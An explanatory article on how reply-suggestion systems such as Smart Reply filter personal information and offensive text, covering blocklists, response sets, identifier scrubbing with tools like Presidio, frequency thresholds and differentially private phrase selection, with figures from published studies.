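# Filtering reply-system text for personal information and offensive content: n-gram blocklists and their limits

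## How reply systems use text, and where it can be filtered

A reply suggestion system takes an incoming email or chat message and offers the recipient a few short answers to send with a tap or edit first. Gmail, Outlook, LinkedIn, Facebook Messenger, Microsoft Teams and Uber all had the feature by 2021, according to *A Dataset and Baselines for Multilingual Reply Suggestion* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021).

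Reply systems learn from real messages, often a hundred million or more, which include phone numbers, diagnoses, quarrels and abuse. A suggested reply that repeated any of this to a stranger would embarrass the company and might hurt the person it came from. Developers therefore filter the text, most simply with a blocklist of banned words and short phrases. Software compares each text with the list and removes or withholds whatever matches. Engineers call the entries n-grams, meaning sequences of n consecutive words.

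### One email through Smart Reply

Google launched Smart Reply in its Inbox email app in November 2015. Kannan, Kurach and colleagues (2016) described the system in *Smart Reply*. By then, it assisted with 10% of the replies that Inbox users sent from phones. One of their example emails contains the question, "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?"

The software first preprocesses the text. It identifies the language, discards non-English text, and splits the rest into sentences, words and punctuation marks. It removes quoted and forwarded messages, greetings such as "Hi John" and sign-offs. It also replaces rare words, personal names, web and email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders. This is a first instance of scrubbing, which means detecting identifiers and deleting or replacing them. Google preprocessed its training data the same way, which left 238 million messages, 153 million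 of which had no reply.

A small neural network, the triggering model, then determines whether the system should suggest replies. It estimates the probability that the recipient will answer the message from a phone. Its inputs include the message's single words and word pairs (unigrams and bigrams) and social signals, such as whether the sender is in the recipient's address book. If the probability is below a threshold, the process stops and the user sees no suggestions. Smart Reply made suggestions for about 11% of messages.

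Kannan and colleagues say this step should screen out sensitive topics, as well as promotional mail and open-ended questions. But the network's training labels recorded only whether a message got a reply, so it could learn to avoid sensitive mail only to the extent that people answer such mail less often from their phones. The paper describes no separate detector for sensitive topics.

The meeting request passes, and scoring begins. A larger network, an LSTM, processes the message word by word and then assigns a probability to any candidate reply. For a message *o* and a reply *r* of *m* words, it computes

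$$P(r \mid o) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} P(r_i \mid o, r_1, \ldots, r_{i-1})$$

that is, it multiplies together the probability of each word given the message and the words before it. A network of this kind can compose sentences of its own. Google confined it instead to a response set, a fixed collection of replies that the company drew from frequent anonymised sentences and that human raters checked. The search builds replies from left to right, keeps only the most probable beginnings, and drops any beginning that no member of the response set shares. With 16 beginnings in play, it found the same best reply as an exhaustive search 93% of the time.

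Kannan and colleagues considered letting the network write freely from a restricted vocabulary. They concluded that this might deal with profanity and misspellings but not with the many ways of phrasing something offensive. They cite "Leave me alone" and "thanks hon!" as unsuitable replies, and no sensible list would ban any of the words in either.

An early prototype had a related fault. According to Google Research's *Computer, respond to this email* (2015), it suggested "I love you" in reply to almost anything, because the phrase is very common in email and so was a safe guess. The team fixed this by adjusting each reply's score for how common the reply is in general, which favoured replies that suited the particular message.

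The last step is choosing three replies to show. For the meeting request, the highest raw scores went to near-duplicates such as "Yes, I'll be there." and "Yes, I will be there." The software therefore goes down the ranking and skips any reply whose intent an earlier one already covers. If the leading candidates include a yes but no refusal, it searches again among negative replies only and puts the best of them in third place. The user sees "Sure, I'll be there.", "Yes, I can." and "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow." This step matters for filtering the response set because it deliberately raises replies from far down the ranking. As a result, Smart Reply produced about 12,900 different suggestions a day, and cleaning only the few hundred most popular would have left most of them unexamined.

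### Selecting replies and composing them

Because its search could never leave the response set, Smart Reply was in practice a retrieval system, which selects from a fixed collection, rather than a generative system, which composes text word by word. Zhang and colleagues class the 2016 Smart Reply as generative because of its LSTM, but for filtering, the text that can reach a user is what matters.

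Google soon dropped the LSTM. Henderson, Al-Rfou and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply*, turned each message and reply into a vector (a list of numbers) and chose the replies whose vectors had the highest dot product with the message's vector. They could prepare the reply vectors in advance, so the system needed far less computation to run. Microsoft's Skype used a similar design with about 30,000 replies. Deb, Bailey and Shokouhi (2019), in *Diversifying Reply Suggestions using a Matching-Conditional Variational Autoencoder*, explain that production systems typically keep a curated set of replies for control and to prevent inappropriate responses.

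A response set is much easier to control than a generative system's output. One person could read Skype's whole response set in about 42 hours, at five seconds a reply. A generative system with a vocabulary of 100,000 words, roughly the size of Skype's, has 10<sup>50</sup> possible ten-word outputs. Nearly all are gibberish, but the rest are still too many to check before release.

Zhang and colleagues trained a retrieval model and a generative model on English Reddit exchanges and asked crowd workers which set of three suggestions they would rather send. On average, the workers preferred the generated suggestions, which were more specific but also less reliable. For example, in reply to someone who had received no stickers with a body lotion order, the generative model suggested "I'm so sorry" three times, while the retrieval model suggested "What did you order?"

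Zhang and colleagues claim that a curated response set guarantees safe output. That is true of each reply on its own, but not of a reply paired with a message. For example, "Sounds good!" is harmless by itself but could hurt someone who has just written about a death. In Deb and colleagues' tests, Skype's production model, which chose from vetted replies, had a defect rate of 7.76%, where a defect was a suggestion that human judges deemed incorrect for the message. Few of these defects can have been offensive, but inspecting the response set had not prevented them.

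### Four places for a filter

A developer can filter the training text, the response set, the incoming message or the output.

Filtering the training text removes material before any model learns from it. This matters most for generative systems, which are prone to memorising passages from their training text and can reproduce them. A model cannot reproduce a phone number from training text that never contained it, but it can still assemble an insult from ordinary words that no filter would remove. In a retrieval system, the model learns from the training text which replies suit which messages, and users see wording from that text only if it is also in the response set.

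Only retrieval systems have a response set, and filtering it gives the developer the most control of the four, because no user can receive a reply that has been deleted from it. Microsoft filtered Skype's candidate replies for spam, offensive language and non-English vocabulary, and removed personal information from them, before keeping the most frequent. This filtering isn't urgent, so developers can use slow software and human reviewers. However, they cannot know at this stage which messages the remaining replies will answer.

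A filter on the incoming message can supply some of that missing context. It can withhold all suggestions when a message concerns a bereavement or a dismissal, whatever the replies would have been. It can also replace names in the message with placeholders, as Smart Reply's preprocessing did, so that the model has no name to repeat. However, harmless messages that the filter wrongly flags as delicate also get no suggestions, and the filter doesn't stop a bad reply to a message that looks routine.

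The output filter runs last. In a generative system, the reply's wording does not exist before this stage, so it can only be checked here. The filter can check the reply together with the message it answers, but it must run while the user waits, and it can do little except withhold the reply or request another. In a retrieval system, if a blocklist has already been applied to the response set, applying it again to the reply alone catches nothing new unless the list has been updated since release.

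### Cleaning mail that engineers may not read

Wherever they filter the text, engineers usually can't see it, because reading people's private messages would itself be a disclosure of the kind the filters are meant to prevent. Google Research's rule was that no humans could read users' email, and it compared the work to solving a puzzle blindfolded. In Kannan and colleagues' system, the mail stayed encrypted, and engineers could inspect only aggregate statistics on anonymised sentences that occurred across many users. Microsoft called its Skype data "eyes-off", meaning that nobody could look at the training or validation messages. Microsoft's *How Azure Machine Learning service powers suggested replies in Outlook* describes a training set of over 100 million messages inside a processing pipeline that enforces privacy checks.

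The rule protects users but makes the filters hard to test. Engineers can see that "Sounds good" occurs very often, but they can't see a sentence that only one person wrote, which is more likely to contain an address or mention an illness. Such sentences are common. In a sample of 10 million short replies, Kannan and colleagues found that more than 40% occurred only once. To find out what a filter misses, developers must therefore test it on other text. Deb and colleagues had crowd workers write 2,000 messages for their evaluation, and Zhang and colleagues used public Reddit threads. These sources may not contain the same names, slang or abuse as private mail, so an error rate measured on them may not apply to private mail.

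### Measuring a filter's errors

Any such test needs a definition of the unwanted text. Personal information is text that identifies a person or discloses something about an identifiable person. "Call Maria on 555 0142" qualifies. "Hope the chemo goes well" contains no identifier, but it discloses a person's cancer treatment to any reader who can work out whom it concerns. Offensive content is text likely to insult, demean, threaten or shock the person who receives it, though people disagree about what counts.

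A blocklist is a lexical filter that matches strings without any model of meaning. A text of *m* words contains *m* − *n* + 1 n-grams of length *n*, so "leave me alone" contains three unigrams, two bigrams ("leave me" and "me alone") and one trigram. A blocklist containing that trigram catches "leave me alone" but misses "leave me be".

Suppose that a developer tests a filter on 100 replies, of which people have judged 10 to be unwanted. The figures are invented.

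| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Acceptable | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

Suppose 10 of 100 replies are unwanted, and a filter flags 12 replies, including 6 of the unwanted ones. Recall is the share of unwanted replies that the filter catches, here 6 of 10, or 60%. Precision is the share of flagged replies that are unwanted, here 6 of 12, or 50%. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable replies that the filter flags, here 6 of 90, or about 6.7%. Of the 88 replies that reach users, 4 are unwanted, or about 4.5%.

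Precision depends heavily on how rare the unwanted text is. Zhang and colleagues' filters for toxic language removed about one percent of their Reddit examples. Suppose one reply in a hundred is unwanted, and the filter in the table keeps the same recall and false positive rate. Among 10,000 replies, it catches 60 of the 100 bad ones and wrongly flags 660 good ones, so precision drops from 50% to about 8%. Losing those good replies is acceptable in a retrieval system, because its developers have millions of common sentences to choose from. When the filter runs on a generative system's output, each of the 660 errors withholds a reply that someone could have used.

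### Reply suggestion in 2025 and 2026

The large mail products have been moving towards generating replies, and Google has gone a long way. Smart Reply, which offered three quick responses, came to Gmail in 2017, when it already accounted for about 12% of mobile replies in Inbox (Strope and Kurzweil, 2017, *Efficient Smart Reply, now for Gmail*). In 2024, Google announced longer suggestions from its language model, Gemini, that take the whole email thread into account, at first only for paying customers (*Gemini in Gmail will now provide contextual Smart Replies*). In January 2026, it introduced Suggested Replies, a free update to Smart Replies that writes in the user's own style (*Gmail is entering the Gemini era*). The feature works only in English. Personal accounts without a paid plan can use it only in the United States, according to Google's *Learn about Gemini features in Gmail*. On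 10 November, Google began extending "Help me write", which drafts full emails from a prompt, to all adult Workspace users, switched on by default (Google, 2026).

Microsoft offers both suggested replies and generated drafts. *Use suggested replies in Outlook* describes three short suggestions from a model that runs on the same servers as the user's mailbox, but doesn't specify whether the model selects or composes them. *Create quicker responses using Reply with Copilot in Outlook for Mac* describes a feature in which the user picks a reply option and the Copilot assistant generates a full draft from it. In Apple's Mail app, choosing a suggestion prompts Apple Intelligence to draft the reply.

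A composed reply is not chosen from a response set, so the firmest of the four controls is lost. The system also uses personal information deliberately. Blake Barnes, Gmail's head of product, told reporters that the software analyses past emails for a user's writing style and for "what's going on in your life" (Munis, 2026, *Google takes first steps toward an AI product that can actually tackle*). Google says that, for subscribers to eligible plans, Suggested Replies may take details such as flight times and hotel booking codes from their mail. It also warns that its Gemini features may suggest inaccurate or inappropriate information. A scrubber would normally delete a booking code, but Gmail inserts it on purpose because the user may well want to send it. Whether this helps the user or leaks private information depends on who will receive the reply.

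## Removing personal information by scrubbing and frequency thresholds

All users share the same response set, so it should not contain details from one person's mail. Developers remove these details by scrubbing and by applying a frequency threshold. Scrubbing targets identifiers, while the threshold keeps a phrase only if enough different users wrote it, regardless of its content. The two methods tend to miss different details, so they work best together.

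### Finding and replacing identifiers

Suppose a user writes, "Maria, call Will on 555 0142 or write to will@example.com." A scrubber first looks for identifiers with a regular format. It uses regular expressions, which are formulas that describe sets of strings. A simple one for email addresses is

`[A-Za-z0-9._%+-]+@[A-Za-z0-9.-]+\.[A-Za-z]{2,}`

A pattern for email addresses can match a run of letters, digits and certain punctuation marks, followed by an @ sign, a domain name, a full stop and an ending of at least two letters. Web addresses are nearly as easy to match, since most begin with "http" or "www". Phone numbers are harder because countries group the digits differently and people leave out area codes. A pattern loose enough to match every format also matches order numbers. The last digit of a payment card number is calculated from the others by a fixed rule, so software can reject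 about nine in ten random strings of digits of the right length.

Names have no regular format, so the scrubber finds them with named-entity recognition, in which a trained model predicts whether each word is part of the name of a person, place or organisation. The model uses the neighbouring words, so it can often distinguish "call Will" from "I will call".

Many developers use Presidio, a free Microsoft tool that combines the two techniques. *Hardening x402* (2026), a paper about removing personal information from automated payments, describes how it works. Presidio uses regular expressions to find identifiers with fixed formats and a model from the spaCy software library to find names. For each suspected identifier, it returns the type, the position in the text and a confidence score. The scores are rough weights, not probabilities. A pattern match scores 1.0 if a check digit confirms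 it and 0.85 otherwise. Developers set a minimum score, and raising it reduces false alarms but lets more identifiers through.

The developer can then delete each match or replace it with a placeholder. Deletion can leave text like "call on or write to", which is poor training material. A placeholder keeps the sentence whole, and *The German Commons* (2025), a large collection of openly licensed German text, uses generic stand-ins for this reason. Placeholders also help with counting, because "Call me on 555 0142" and "Call me on 555 0199" become the same sentence and the developer can see that the wording is common. Users can't send a reply with a placeholder in it, so the developer must leave such replies out of the response set or have software fill in the gap.

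A generative model trained on scrubbed text can reproduce the placeholders in its output. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) compares language models trained on medical and legal conversations with and without scrubbing by Presidio. Some of the test tasks required personal details supplied by the user or a document, such as the phone number for an email to a doctor. The models trained on unscrubbed text never left a placeholder in these replies. After training on scrubbed text, only 64.3% of the medical replies and 84.8% of the legal ones were free of placeholders, although general measures of quality barely changed.

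### How much the detectors catch

Recall varies greatly between types of identifier. In *Mind the Gap*, Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026) tested Presidio and Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model prompted to list the identifiers, on sentence templates filled with invented personal details. They made 100 tidy examples and 560 messy ones, with typos, missing punctuation, mixed languages and abbreviations such as "ph: 212-555-0123". A detection counted if it overlapped the true identifier and had the right type.

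The table shows their results alongside Presidio's results on the medical conversations from the placeholder experiments. The Presidio figures count an identifier as caught if Presidio masked it under any label, because the label doesn't matter for removal.

| Identifier | Presidio recall, tidy / messy | Qwen recall, tidy / messy | Presidio on medical text, recall / precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 1.00 / 0.95 | 1.00 / 0.94 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
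| Phone number | 0.80 / 0.76 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| US Social Security number | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.92 | – |
| Card number | 0.90 / 0.70 | 1.00 / 0.54 | – |
| Web address | – | – | 1.00 / 0.63 |
| Person's name | 0.97 / 0.95 | 0.73 / 0.78 | 1.00 / 0.69 |
| Location | 0.73 / 0.46 | 0.94 / 0.47 | 0.62 / 0.56 |
| Date (of birth, in the first two tests) | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.13 |

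Email addresses are easy to catch, but both tools missed more than half of the locations in messy text. Zafar and Nowaczyk attribute these misses partly to unfamiliar town names such as "Kellieborough", which their software had made up, so real towns may be easier to catch. Presidio masked every personal date in the medical text, but about seven in eight of the items it masked as dates were something else, such as medication quantities.

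Qwen's figure for card numbers understates how well the model would work in a scrubber. It labelled nearly half of the card numbers as Social Security numbers, which the scoring counted as misses, but a scrubber would still have removed them. A more serious fault is that the software could not read 14 of the model's 560 answers on messy text, so it extracted no identifiers from them. A developer would have to discard those messages or run the model again.

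A detector's recall can differ widely between collections of text. Presidio caught 99% of phone numbers in the medical conversations and 76% in the messy templates. On SPY, a public test set of legal and medical text, it caught 66% to 68%, while a model trained for the task caught 97% to 99%, according to *GLiNER Guard* (2026). Commercial services also vary. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of 400,000 documents, compared four detectors on 1,773 documents that people had annotated. Presidio found 97% of the documents with Social Security numbers, Google's service 93%, Amazon's 77% and Microsoft Azure's 70%. Seven of the eleven types of sensitive information that the auditors recorded could not be detected by any of the four tools.

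Coverage also explains much of Presidio's poor performance in a broader test. In *REDACT*, Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages, with 51 types of personal information. Presidio found 23% of the identifiers written out in full and 2% of partial ones, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a Social Security number. For the most sensitive types, which include medical information, religion and criminal offences, its recall was 7%, compared with 77% for the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6. Pattern matching was unlikely to do well here because people can mention an illness in any words.

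Measured recall also depends on the scoring rule. Presidio's recall was only 13% in *PIIBench* (2026), which credits a detection only if its type and both its ends are exactly right. This is too strict for scrubbing, because masking "Dr Maria Lopez" scores nothing if the answer key has "Maria Lopez", even though the name is gone. Zafar and Nowaczyk used a looser rule, which is too lenient because it gives full credit for masking "Maria" and leaving "Lopez".

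False alarms are common in text with many numbers. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) reports that Presidio's precision on maths tutoring chats was between 23% and 25%, because it mistook numbers in the maths for identifiers. Short replies are full of times, prices and quantities, so a developer should expect many similar mistakes. These do little harm when the goal is to build a response set, because plenty of other replies remain if one like "See you at 10" is wrongly removed.

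Misses are more serious, and even a low miss rate leaves many identifiers in a large collection. The Slovak part of FineWeb2, a web collection for training language models, has about 26.5 million documents (Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan, *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, 2026). If scrubbing left an identifier in one document in 10,000, about 2,600 documents would still contain one. The compilers of CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion captioned images, blurred faces using a detector with a measured recall of about 91%. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the detector missed at least 100 million faces.

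### Keeping only what many people wrote

A frequency threshold needs no list of identifier types. The developer collects each user's distinct replies, counts how many users wrote each one, and keeps those written by at least *k* users. Counting users rather than occurrences is important because one person can repeat a sentence that nobody else uses, as when an estate agent ends 5,000 emails with "Ring me at the Elm Street office." Some developers count occurrences anyway; Zhang and colleagues required at least twenty for their multilingual dataset.

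The threshold removes some of the names that the scrubber misses. Named-entity models have most trouble with unusual names, but few users write any particular unusual name, so a reply containing one is unlikely to reach *k*. "Thanks, Maria" would pass most thresholds because so many people write to a Maria, but scrubbers easily catch common names like hers. This works only for a response set. A developer preparing training text for a generative system can't throw out every rare sentence, because little text would be left, so the names that the scrubber misses stay in the training text.

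A fixed threshold still doesn't guarantee privacy. Ramadan, Withers and Orr (2021), in *N-grams Bayesian Differential Privacy*, point out that rules of this kind, known as *k*-anonymity, are deterministic and vulnerable to attackers who combine the released data with other knowledge. Suppose that *k* is 20 and an attacker wants to know whether anyone has written a certain sentence. The attacker sends it from 19 accounts. If the sentence later appears among the suggestions, at least one other person wrote it. The attack is laborious and requires guessing the sentence beforehand, but the threshold is not a measure of how likely such attacks are to succeed.

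### Microsoft's three steps

Microsoft's *Assistive AI Makes Replying Easier* describes a process that combines scrubbing, a threshold with a mathematical guarantee, and human review. The company starts with hundreds of millions of replies from emails and chats.

1. Software keeps only short, popular replies with no visible identifiers. It doesn't need placeholders, since it can simply drop a reply that contains a phone number.
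2. A differentially private algorithm narrows the selection further.
3. The selected replies leave the protected environment, and people check that they are generic, grammatical and free of offensive, inappropriate or biased statements.

People read replies only after the second step has limited what the selection can reveal about any one user, so human review doesn't break the "eyes-off" rule.

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what is released. Take two databases, *D* and *D′*, which are identical except that one of them also contains the data of one more user. A randomised algorithm *A* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible outputs,

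$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The parameter ε (epsilon) limits the factor by which one user's data can change the probability of any outcome, and δ (delta) is a small additional allowance. Smaller values mean more privacy. Microsoft reports an ε of 4 and a δ below 10<sup>−7</sup>.

If only Maria wrote a sentence, the chance that the algorithm releases it is at most δ, or one in ten million, even with an ε of 4. The algorithm can't release the sentence without her data, so multiplying that zero chance by *e*<sup>4</sup> still gives zero, and only δ remains. The limit is much looser for outcomes that are possible without her data. Since *e*<sup>4</sup> is about 55, an outcome with a 1% chance without her data could have up to a 55% chance with it.

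This limit applies to each user, so with 100 million users and a δ of 10<sup>−7</sup>, the guarantee would still allow an average of ten people to have a private sentence released. Microsoft doesn't report how many users' data it draws on. The reviewers in the third step could remove such a sentence if they recognised it as personal.

The guarantee also doesn't cover secrets that many people share. If hundreds of employees have written the same door code, no single employee's data has much effect on whether the code is released.

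### How private selection works

*Differentially Private Set Union* (Gopi, Gulhane and colleagues, 2020), written at Microsoft, sets out the mathematics behind this kind of selection, and the first application it mentions is suggested replies. Each user has a set of phrases, and the algorithm must release as many phrases as it can without revealing too much about any user. It releases the phrases without their counts. This is easier than releasing both because, as Ramadan and colleagues note, the noise needed to protect the counts of millions of different n-grams makes those counts much less useful.

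The simplest version has four steps:

1. **Limit.** If a user has more than a set number of phrases, the software picks that number at random.
2. **Share.** Each user has a total weight of 1, which the software divides equally among that user's phrases.
3. **Add noise.** The software adds up the weights for each phrase. To each total it adds a random number from a Laplace distribution, which is centred on zero and has a scale of 1/ε. Most of these numbers are small.
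4. **Release.** The software releases the phrases whose noisy totals exceed a threshold, ρ, and discards the totals.

The first two steps ensure that no user can change the totals by more than 1 altogether, and the noise hides a change of that size. One user's contribution then only changes the probability that a phrase passes the threshold, whereas without noise it could take the phrase over with certainty, as in the attack with 19 accounts.

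The threshold is easiest to calculate when each user contributes one phrase. A phrase that only Maria contributed has a weight of 1, so the software releases it only if the noise exceeds ρ − 1. For Laplace noise of scale 1/ε, the probability of this is ½*e*<sup>−ε(ρ−1)</sup>. Setting it equal to δ and solving for ρ gives

$$\rho = 1 + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{1}{2\delta}$$

With ε = 4 and δ = 10<sup>−7</sup>, the logarithm is about 15.4, and ρ is about 4.86. The chance of release then depends on how many users contributed the phrase:

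| Users contributing the phrase | Chance of release |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001% |
| 2 | 0.0005% |
| 3 | 0.03% |
| 4 | 1.6% |
| 5 | 72% |
| 6 | 99.5% |

Up to four users, each additional one multiplies the chance by about 55, which is the limit that ε sets.

Six users may seem very few, but each of them contributed only one phrase. Most people write many different replies. Suppose instead that everyone contributes 100 phrases, each with a weight of 0.01. The general formula for the threshold, with a limit of Δ<sub>0</sub> phrases per user, is

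$$\rho = \max_{1 \le t \le \Delta_0}\left[\frac{1}{t} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{1}{2\left(1-(1-\delta)^{1/t}\right)}\right]$$

Here *t* is the number of a user's phrases that nobody else contributed. The more there are, the more likely the noise is to push at least one of them over the threshold, so the threshold has to rise slightly. With a limit of 100, the threshold is about 5.02. But each user now adds only 0.01 to a phrase's count, so a phrase needs 502 users for an even chance of release and about 600 for a 99% chance.

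Going back to one phrase per user would not avoid this. If each user has 100 phrases and the software picks one at random, a phrase that 500 people use will get about five contributions. Either way, a phrase needs hundreds of users because each person's limited influence is spread across everything they write.

Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise lets users give each phrase more weight, because the limit then applies to the sum of the squares of a user's weights. Someone with 100 phrases can give each of them 0.1 instead of 0.01. Gopi and colleagues also let users' weights depend on one another. The software goes through the users in turn and directs more of each user's weight to phrases still far from the target level, so that less is wasted on phrases that have already reached it.

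They tested these methods on single words from the Reddit posts of 223,388 users, with ε = 3, δ of about 0.000045 and a limit of 100 words per user. Equal shares released 3,875 words with Laplace noise and 8,904 with Gaussian noise. Adjusting the shares raised the count to 16,954, so in this test a method with a formal guarantee released slightly more words than a plain threshold of 18 users, which would release 16,612. Microsoft's δ is hundreds of times smaller, which would let fewer words through, though its ε is somewhat looser.

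The adjusted version is less practical because it must handle users in order, whereas equal sharing needs only simple counting, which many computers can do at once. *Scalable Private Partition Selection via Adaptive Weighting* (2025) proposes a way to adapt the weights that suits very large datasets.

The proofs are also easy to get wrong. Kulkarni, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, returned to the problem in *Early Discoveries of Algorithm II* (2026) with an AI research agent called Algorithmist. The agent found an error in a published proof for one of the sharing rules, ℓ<sub>1</sub>-descent. In a counterexample with three items, one user could change the totals by more than the Gaussian noise was designed to hide. A test of the software also showed that it did not provide the promised privacy. The error does not affect equal sharing or the rule that released 16,954 words, which Kulkarni describes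 as provably correct and close to the best possible of its kind.

### Building long phrases from short ones

Equal sharing works badly for n-grams because there are so many. A ten-word message contains 55 n-grams of all lengths, and a user with a few hundred messages may have thousands. If the algorithm treats each as a separate item, nearly all the weight goes to long sequences that nobody else has written.

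Kim, Gopi and colleagues (2021), in *Differentially Private n-gram Extraction*, avoid this by building up from single words. Their algorithm first selects a private vocabulary. It then considers only bigrams whose words are both in the vocabulary, adds up the users' weights for them, adds noise and selects again. At each later length, it considers an n-gram only if both of the n-grams one word shorter inside it have been selected. For example, "sounds good to me" is a candidate only if "sounds good to" and "good to me" have already been released. Users therefore put no weight on sequences with an unpopular part, which are unlikely to be popular themselves.

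On Reddit text, with ε = 4 and δ = 10<sup>−7</sup>, the new method released 480,191 n-grams of up to nine words. The old method, which treats all n-grams as separate items, released 124,637. The difference was greatest for long phrases, which matter most for replies. The new method released 9,019 eight-word phrases, while the old one released 329 even when it used its whole privacy budget on that length.

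The allowance has to cover all nine lengths because privacy losses add up. The simplest accounting sums the ε and δ of successive releases from the same users' data. Losses also add up when a company regularly rebuilds its response set. Twelve monthly releases at ε = 4 would have a total ε of 48 for someone whose messages were in all of them, although more careful accounting gives a lower figure.

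The algorithm builds phrases from parts and adds noise to every candidate, so a few phrases that nobody wrote pass the threshold by chance. Kim and colleagues set the thresholds so that these spurious n-grams make up at most about 1% of the output. Spurious n-grams reveal nobody's words, but they can be ungrammatical or inappropriate. For example, if a developer has removed every message containing "leave me alone", the algorithm could still assemble the phrase from "leave me" and "me alone". A blocklist therefore has to run on the output of this step, even if it has already run on the input.

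Kulkarni's agent also improved this method by dropping candidates whose parts only just passed at the previous length and lowering the threshold for those whose parts passed easily. Both changes use only noisy totals that the guarantee already covers, so they cause no further loss of privacy. Performance improved by 5% to 84% across four datasets, though Kulkarni warns that the exact figures depend on details of the software and the tests. On Reddit text, the share of spurious n-grams rose from 0.6% to 8.7%. For a response set, the change is worth making only if reviewers have time to remove the extra ones.

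The agent also showed why the threshold should not be lower for phrases that someone has written than for phrases that nobody has, even though that would be convenient. With two thresholds, removing one user could change which one applied. In the agent's example, this changed the probability of an outcome by a factor of more than 651, compared with at most 1.2 under a single threshold.

### Useful replies that are lost

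A threshold removes rare replies whether or not they contain anything personal, and most of them are harmless. Many of the short replies in Kannan and colleagues' sample occurred only once, and probably no more than a small fraction of those contained secrets. "The plumber can come on Thursday" and "I've sent the form to payroll" are useful and reveal little, but few people will have written exactly those words. The remaining replies are generic, which is a loss because Zhang and colleagues' crowd workers preferred more specific suggestions.

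Frequency thresholds remove a larger share of long replies than of short ones. Kim and colleagues' method recovered 90% of the six- to eight-word phrases that appeared at least 100 times in the Reddit data, but few long phrases appear that often. It released 119,039 four-word phrases and only 2,748 nine-word ones.

Differences in wording make the problem worse. If 3,000 people thank a colleague for an update in 30 different ways, each version may have only 100 users, and none will reach a threshold of 600. Google's system grouped such variants by reducing each sentence to a standard grammatical form, but only after selecting the most frequent sentences. A developer could group the variants before counting, so that they pass or fail together. Someone could then write a suitable version of each form that passes.

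Smaller groups of users are at a further disadvantage because the threshold is an absolute number. Six hundred people are 0.006% of ten million English speakers but 0.6% of 100,000 speakers of another language, so a reply has to be a hundred times as popular among the smaller group. The same applies to nurses, lawyers and others with specialised vocabularies. Lowering the threshold for these groups would weaken privacy for people who are often easier to identify already. A safer remedy is to pay people who know the language or profession to write the missing replies, which uses nobody's private mail.

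## Personal information that the filters miss

Scrubbing and thresholds discard many harmless replies but still let some personal information through. Both filter text by its wording, but whether a text identifies someone also depends on how rare its facts are, who already knows them and who is reading.

### Identifiers in unusual form

"Ring me on five five five, oh one four two" contains a phone number but no digits, so a regular expression for phone numbers misses it. People spell out phone numbers when they dictate a message or want to hide the number from spam software.

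In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how much such variation matters. They built 100 profiles from American census survey records. Each had five indirect identifiers, such as date of birth, occupation and marital status, and one made-up direct identifier, such as a phone number or email address. The language model GPT-4.1 then wrote conversations that mentioned these details in standard form, in an unusual form (slang, odd formatting or partial masking), or only by implication. The implied versions covered only indirect identifiers, since a conversation can't realistically hint at a phone number.

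After a tool anonymised each text, GPT-4.1 tried to recover the personal details. The researchers counted a person as re-identified if GPT-4.1 recovered the direct identifier, or if the indirect identifiers it recovered gave more than a one-in-five chance of picking the right person out of the US population. The table shows the share of people re-identified.

| Tool | Standard form | Unusual form | Only implied |
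|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Microsoft Azure | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| Scrubadub (pattern and name matching) | 37% | 89% | 29% |
| GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's scrubbing prompt | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Average of 12 tools | 44% | 69% | 28% |

Azure's tool did well partly because it also deleted a lot of harmless text. Presidio did much worse outside English. On a smaller set of texts in standard form, its miss rate was 48% in English, 88% in Spanish and 86% in Chinese.

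These rates would be lower for ordinary mail, because Krčo and colleagues chose only people whom their five traits would almost certainly single out. The comparison between the columns is more useful. Most of the remaining risk came from indirect identifiers when the details were in standard form, but when the form was unusual, tools like Presidio and Scrubadub mostly failed on the direct identifiers they are built to find.

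One method did far better by having a language model guess personal details from the text, rewriting the text to prevent those guesses, and repeating the process. When the researchers specified which 15 details to protect, it cut re-identification to 2% for standard forms and 18% for unusual ones. With Presidio's general list of identifier types, the rates were 56% and 84%. The results with the general list are more realistic, because a developer scrubbing real mail doesn't know in advance which personal details the mail will contain or imply.

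A frequency threshold would remove most spelled-out phone numbers from a response set, but the numbers would stay in a generative system's training text.

### Sentences that point to one person

"Good luck with the second round of chemo" contains no identifier. It is probably harmless in a response set, since it fits thousands of patients. But if a training collection keeps whole conversations together, nearby messages may reveal whom the sentence is about.

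Every further detail narrows the field. Imagine a firm with 4,000 staff, of whom 20 are having chemotherapy and 40 are about to move to Oslo. If the two facts are unrelated, the expected number of staff who fit both is

$$4{,}000 \times \frac{20}{4{,}000} \times \frac{40}{4{,}000} = 0.2$$

If one person fits both facts, there is a better than 80% chance that nobody else does. Neither fact is an identifier, and a scrubber that removed "Oslo" would leave the mention of chemotherapy.

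Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, tested how well an attacker could exploit such details. The attacker knew three facts about a person, worded differently from the original record, and used search software that compares meanings to find that person's record in a scrubbed collection. The two collections were patient descriptions from American medical exam questions and real conversations with ChatGPT. After Azure's tool had scrubbed the records, the attacker still found the right one 79% of the time in the medical collection and 82% in the conversations, compared with 92% and 97% without scrubbing.

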